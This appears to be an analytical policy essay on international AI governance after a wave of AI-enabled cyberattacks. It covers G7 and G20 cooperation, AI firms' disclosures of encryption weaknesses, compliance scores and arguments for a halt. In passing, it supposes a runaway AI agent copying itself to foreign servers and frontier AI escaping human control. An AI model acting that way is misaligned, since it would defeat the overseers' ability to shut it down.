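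Two parts of the compact directly continue the October discussion. Disclosure would be a form of information sharing, and independent checks would go further than developers' own measures. But the compact is still a British proposal. Governments can easily promise to keep humans in control, because almost none will argue for the opposite. Agreeing on who may inspect an American or Chinese model would be much harder, and a G20 text weak enough for everyone to accept might add little to the Paris call.

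Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. There is a case for this order, since most leading developers are outside Britain and may resist separate British rules. But if the talks stall, Britain would have neither the compact nor the law. It could reduce that risk by preparing the bill during the talks.

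### Japan's measures at home

Japan has done more domestically than the G7 has done collectively, but it was responding to the intrusions, and it held its first meetings and issued its first public warnings before the digital ministers met. The new reporting duty on infrastructure operators comes from a 2025 law.

The response escalated on 26 October, when Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae first convened the ministers responsible for cybersecurity. According to 春夏冬's account of the meeting, she ordered them to collect information from victims and promised an "emergency response package" within the following week.

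Collecting cases from every industry fills a gap, because the new reporting law does not cover most companies and the privacy regulator's figures include little about the attackers' methods. Ministries could learn which tools the intruders used by asking victims directly.

Better information will not by itself repair a neglected website, so small organisations will also need practical help to find and fix their weaknesses.

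According to 春夏冬, Japan would need a cross-ministry arrangement for a high-level group. The ministers' meetings are also a first step toward one. Other countries will benefit only if Japan shares what it collects.

### Who heard about the encryption weaknesses?

AI companies disclosed discoveries about encryption around the start of December. Some of the results were public and others were secret. The discoveries are an early test of the promises to share information.

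Anthropic published four research papers on 30 November, so every government could read them at the same time and have its own experts check them. Outside cryptographers assessed the papers within days and found no break in the main American cryptographic standards. On 3 December, the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in those standards (*NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, 2026).

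According to the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), dated 5 December, the two companies had also found weaknesses that they did not publish, and had told the US government about them. The companies described no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

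The order of events is only partly public. The US government must have known about the discoveries by the first days of December, because they led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer encryption that week. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the unpublished discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers, so it also knew by then. It is unclear whether the British government learned of them from the companies, the US government or its own experts.

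These statements do not show that Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan or the EU received the details. They may have received them privately, which would be normal for something this sensitive. But there is no public evidence that anyone used a G7 channel, and both governments known to have been informed belong to the Five Eyes.

There are good reasons for secrecy here, since any additional government that learns of a weakness could leak or exploit it. The public advice to switch faster was also a useful form of sharing, because a bank in Milan can follow it without knowing what the weakness is. But the bank can't judge which of its systems to replace first, and an Italian agency with no more information can't help it decide.

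The US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency, according to a New York Times report that Digg summarized in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. The agency both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so allies have some reason to want their own direct contact with the companies.

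The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her point also supports telling trusted allies early. If another laboratory may find the same weakness within months, withholding it from the French or Japanese government keeps it secret for only a short time and denies their defenders the chance to prepare.

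France, Japan, Canada, Britain and both companies had signed the Paris call less than a month earlier. They had recognized the value of sharing early signs of serious harm, and an undisclosed weakness in widely used encryption could reasonably count as one. A French official could cite that passage to ask for a briefing, but the call would not oblige anyone to provide one.

### Progress by early December

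| Idea discussed in October | Action so far | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing information on risks and incidents | Firmer: nine governments and nine companies committed to sharing and early warning, without deadlines | Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Measures by developers | Firmer: companies promised shutdown mechanisms and disclosure of known risks, but no common risk limits | Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs; Stanciuc |
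| High-level group | No public sign of it; signatories of the Paris call will explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help | Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Action on misuse | Stronger warning from all seven foreign ministers, followed by more talks | 日本時事新聞 |
| Action on loss of control | Included in the Paris call; missing from accounts of the foreign ministers' declaration | Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs; 日本時事新聞 |
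| Cooperation beyond the G7 | Britain proposed the Manchester Compact for the G20 in 2027 | UK Prime Minister's Office |

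## Can a small group without binding rules reduce the risk?

The G7 can probably reduce some of the risk without binding rules, mainly where its members would gain from cooperating anyway. A government loses little by warning an ally about an attack tool, and it will want the same warning next time. Voluntary promises work much less well when a country or company would have to hold back a profitable model to keep them.

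Critics of relying on the G7 make four arguments: its members break their promises, it leaves out important countries, it depends too much on the United States, and cooperation is too weak a response to the danger.

### Does the G7 keep its promises?

After each summit, the G7 Research Group selects some of the leaders' commitments and checks what every member has done about them by the next summit. In June 2026, the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave the members an average score of 80% for 20 of the 148 commitments from the 2025 summit in Canada. Two of the 20 were about AI, one on helping small firms adopt it and one on using it in energy supply, and both scored 88%. None of the 20 was about AI safety.

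The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) explains the scoring method. A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for work in progress and −1 for failure. The analysts average these scores and convert the result to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100. On AI for small firms, Japan and the United States scored 0 and the other six members, including the EU, scored +1. The average was 0.75, which converts to 87.5%, rounded to 88%.

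A government that has started work on a promise but not finished it gets 50%, so members can average 80% while fully keeping fewer than four promises in five. Of the 160 individual scores in the 2026 report, 106 (about two-thirds) were for full compliance, 45 for partial compliance and 9 for failure.

Under this method, a government fails if the analysts find no evidence that it acted. But an action can count even if the summit did not prompt it, and under the manual, its effect is a separate matter. A country could get full marks for funding AI in small firms even if the firms gained nothing. The scores are therefore decent evidence that governments act in line with their promises, but much weaker evidence that the G7 caused the actions or that the actions worked.

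Others in the research group have calculated averages over longer periods. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) puts compliance with AI commitments since 2018 at 92%, against 78% for all subjects. This is weak support for the group's view that governments keep their promises, because it rests on only four commitments. One was about retraining workers, and another was only to "continue to explore ways" to share research and best practices. Adding the two commitments from 2025 gives an average of about 91% across six. Kirton wrote the paper for an event that Amazon Web Services, which sells AI computing, helped to organise. *G7 France*, by Nancy Scott, reports an average of 74% for a wider set of 22 commitments on digital technology, AI and quantum computing. Scott is the group's legal adviser and also a senior lawyer at the technology company Cisco.

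The record on security is more relevant to the October meeting. According to the G7 Research Group, all members fully complied with a cybersecurity commitment from the 2024 summit, and compliance with a 2025 promise to encourage protection against future quantum computers was 88%. These results suggest that governments act on security promises. But improving their own defences is easier than giving up an advantage, which G7 leaders have rarely promised to do.

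The G7 has mostly kept the promises that analysts have checked, so a better criticism is that it has promised little on AI safety. Kirton found that 21 of the 24 AI commitments in 2018 dealt with risks, but only eight of the 47 in the leaders' 2025 statement on AI did. The October chair's statement would add few commitments to the total, if any, because the manual counts only precise, collective promises of future action, and the ministers only considered the high-level group as an option.

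### The missing countries

China is the most serious omission because its companies lead in open-weight models. If the G7 agreed that developers should test models for hacking ability before publishing their weights, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI would not have to comply, and criminals in Canada or Italy could still download an untested model.

South Korea's absence matters for a different reason. It had evidence about ARTEX before Japan did, and it has its own testing institute. India has no comparable evidence from the 2026 attacks, but it has more people than all the G7 countries together, so a warning system that doesn't reach Indian banks and hospitals leaves a very large number of people unprotected.

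The best reply is that a small group can share things a large one can't. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025), of the research institute RAND Europe, argue that the G7 is unusual in having both leading AI developers and established security cooperation. In June 2025, more than a year before the wave of attacks in Japan, they proposed that its members share intelligence on AI-enabled attacks and jointly study how to evaluate models.

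Secrets are easier to keep in a small group. Suppose each government has a 2% chance of leaking a particular secret, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 13% with seven governments, 33% with 20 and 98% with all 193 members of the United Nations (UN). The real risks are neither equal nor independent, and one hostile member could be a greater risk than a dozen careless ones. Microsoft found attackers linked to the Chinese government using ARTEX, so G7 members have good reason not to give that government a list of the servers they are watching.

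But some useful information isn't secret. Governments could agree with China on a definition of an AI incident or exchange emergency telephone numbers without revealing any weakness. They would need those numbers if a runaway AI agent copied itself to servers in Shanghai, since only the Chinese authorities could order a company there to switch it off.

Other forums already include China. A UN panel of experts published its first report on AI on 1 July 2026, according to *人工知能と戦争* (2026), an editorial in *Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. The panel's co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that the results could be catastrophic if risk management fails to keep up. *Akahata* also reported that the UN Security Council, of which China is a permanent member, met in September to discuss AI and security. The G20 and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC)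 include both China and the United States.

China's government does not object to international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the APEC meeting in Shenzhen in November, President Xi Jinping called for the technology to remain under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. The significance of these statements depends on what China would accept in practice, such as foreign inspectors in its data centres. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see China's diplomacy at the UN as a challenge to the US lead in technology. China could be seeking an advantage and still be sincerely worried about losing control of AI, since an uncontrollable model would also endanger its own government.

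Some small groups have also gained members over time. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, and China, South Korea and India joined between 2007 and 2010. Its recommendations against money laundering are not a treaty, but countries follow them partly because a country's banks suffer if the group publicly lists it as a risk. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets guidelines for exports of nuclear technology, began in the mid-1970s with seven countries, including the Soviet Union. The other six needed the Soviet Union, their main rival, in the group because buyers could otherwise have bought the technology there.

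The G7 could follow the first approach for warnings about attacks, by starting among allies and admitting South Korea early. Limits on open-weight models are more like limits on nuclear exports, because they would achieve little unless the other main supplier took part.

### Washington's position and the 2027 presidency

Most developers of frontier AI are American, so the G7 can do little about their models if the US government objects. It has repeatedly objected to international rules in 2026. On 25 June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg rejected a global framework for governing AI and proposed partnerships among free-market economies instead, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He wanted governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity".

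On 1 September, a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). The United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Later in September, President Donald Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) pointed out that this put him at odds even with Xi.

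Trump repeated the position in Shenzhen on 19 November, a month after the digital ministers met. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," he said, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He also said AI had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully. He has often argued that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

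The administration accepts some control of AI, as it showed in June when it cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models, but it objects to other countries having a say in that control. This objection is harder for the G7 to accommodate than a general dislike of regulation, because a joint decision on which models are safe to release would give six other governments a say.

Canada and several European governments want more shared control. Canada has proposed a body to evaluate models before release, the kind of institution Washington asked the G20 not to create, and France brought eight other governments into the Paris call. The EU can act without the G7 because its AI Act also binds American companies that offer models in Europe, but it cannot make a company offer its best model there. During the Évian summit, Li (2026) observed in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* that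 US strategic interests increasingly shape the global rules that AI companies say they want.

Binding G7 rules are very unlikely while the US position lasts, but cooperation on security is more realistic. The United States took part in the G7's financial cyber exercise in May and joined the foreign ministers' warning about AI misuse in November. It also benefits from such cooperation, because an Italian bank that spots a new attack can help American banks prepare. Helberg's partnerships would also be small groups of friendly countries, so Washington may be comfortable exchanging warnings through the G7.

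The United States has a mixed record of complying with G7 commitments. It had no failures on the six digital commitments from 2025, but it accounted for three of the nine failures across all subjects. The G7 Research Group gave it a final score of 75% on the 2024 summit's commitments, down from 95% in the interim report. Interim reports cover the period up to the turn of the year, so the fall roughly coincided with the change of president in January 2025. However, the president's views don't fully determine what the United States will agree to, since Trump was also in office when the G7 leaders made their 2018 commitments on AI risks.

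In 2027 the United States will chair the G7, the small group that can share secrets, and Britain will chair the G20, which includes China and India. Kirton expects technology to be one of Trump's central themes for the G7 summit. If the United States leaves AI safety off the agenda, the other members could still meet without it, as some did in Paris, but they would have less access to the models and to American intelligence about attacks.

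### Calls for a halt or binding rules

Some critics think better cooperation would still be far too little. On 1 October, three weeks before the ministers' meeting, the Japanese Communist Party's members of parliament asked their government to seek a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. The party's *「AI開発」に関する政府への申し入れ* (2026) describes two dangers. One is that frontier AI escapes human control and attacks infrastructure, disrupts finance or helps escalate a war. The other is that large companies use AI in ways that destroy jobs, violate rights and harm the environment.

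The party wants Japan to ask the United States, China and other countries developing frontier AI to suspend or ban its development and regulate it at once. It also wants UN talks on an agreement that includes safety checks and international monitoring. At home, it proposes an independent body to evaluate frontier AI and an end to military uses, including the planned use of AI in the command systems of Japan's armed forces. *Akahata* reported that the members addressed the demand to Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae and the digital minister. *Akahata* also reported that in November the party included the call for an agreement in a draft resolution for its next congress.

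The Communists are a small opposition party, but people with very different politics have made similar demands. In 2023 an open letter from the American Future of Life Institute, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading companies carried on. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and the public strongly supported building it.

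Others want stronger control without a halt. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote in an open letter on 14 September that AI posed unprecedented dangers to human rights. He urged governments and leading AI companies to take emergency action to bring it under meaningful control, according to *Akahata*. The newspaper also reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written two days earlier that developers must slow how fast their models improve. Anthropic could slow down alone, but it would risk losing customers to competitors that didn't.

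Binding rules matter most in the following situation. Suppose two countries each decide whether to release a powerful model or hold it back. The numbers below are invented and show how well the first country does (higher is better).

| The second country | First country holds back | First country releases | First country releases and pays a penalty of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds back | 3 | 4 | 2 |
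| Releases | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Without a penalty, the first country does better by releasing its model, whatever the second does. The second country faces the same choice, so both release and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A binding penalty changes the best choice if somebody can detect violations and enforce it.

Countries don't need the threat of a penalty to use a shared reporting form, because once others use it, a country gains nothing by inventing its own. The G7's informal methods suit this sort of problem much better than one where a country gains by breaking the agreement.

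Better information could also change the numbers in the table. If both governments came to believe that a model might escape their control, releasing it first might be worth 2 instead of 4. Each would then prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. They would still need a way to check on each other, but might not need a penalty. This possibility is the best argument for starting with tests and incident reports, even for people who eventually want a halt.

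Supporters of gathering information first can also argue that a rule based on poor knowledge may miss its target. California's computing threshold, for example, misses cheaper models that are good at hacking. A halt to frontier development would probably not have stopped the attacks on South Korean banks either, because the attackers relied mainly on a cheap model. People who want a halt can reasonably answer that their main concern is a future loss of control, which could do far more damage than the theft of customer records.

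Governments often get information through binding rules, which is a good argument against delaying rules until more is known. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their stockpiles and admit inspectors, and would know much less about each other without that duty. AI companies' voluntary reports contain few incidents, so governments may have to require reports before they can learn enough to decide on stricter limits. Waiting for certainty about loss of control is also risky, because the first clear proof might be a disaster.

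A treaty would not necessarily be strict. The Council of Europe opened a legally binding convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in 2024, and its signatories include the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States. But the convention lets countries choose how to address AI risks from private companies, which develop nearly all frontier models. A voluntary agreement to report attacks within 24 hours might reduce the danger more than a vague treaty.

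On present evidence, governments have a stronger case for compulsory reporting and testing than for an immediate halt. Each country can introduce those duties on its own, and they would help against both misuse and loss of control. A halt would need the United States and China to agree and to verify each other's compliance, and the current US position rules out even an agreement. This argument is about feasibility, and someone who thinks extinction is likely could reasonably say that governments should attempt a halt anyway.

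### Disagreements about facts and about values

More evidence could narrow some of these disputes, but others would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts.

| Dispute | Question of fact | Question of values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promises | Do governments act because of G7 commitments, and does the action reduce harm? | Is partial progress good enough? |
| Membership | Would China share honest reports and protect other countries' secrets? | Should people affected by AI have a say even if that slows decisions? |
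| American influence | Will the United States share warnings and let allies test its companies' models? | Should the country that hosts the developers have the final word? |
| A halt | How likely is loss of control, and could inspectors detect cheating? | How much danger is acceptable in return for AI's benefits? |

The dispute over promises is the most factual. Researchers could compare what governments did before and after making a promise, or compare G7 members with similar countries that made none. The dispute over membership is only partly factual. An Indian official might accept that seven governments keep secrets better than 20 and still object that they are deciding on risks to India without consulting it.

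People disagree about a halt because of both facts and values. Two people could agree that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next decade and that it would save many lives through better medicine in the same period. One might want to continue because the expected benefits are large and sick people need treatment now. The other might want to stop because they believe nobody has the right to impose even that risk on people who never agreed to it. Better tests could change the 1% estimate, but the two could still disagree about how to weigh the risk against the lives AI might save.
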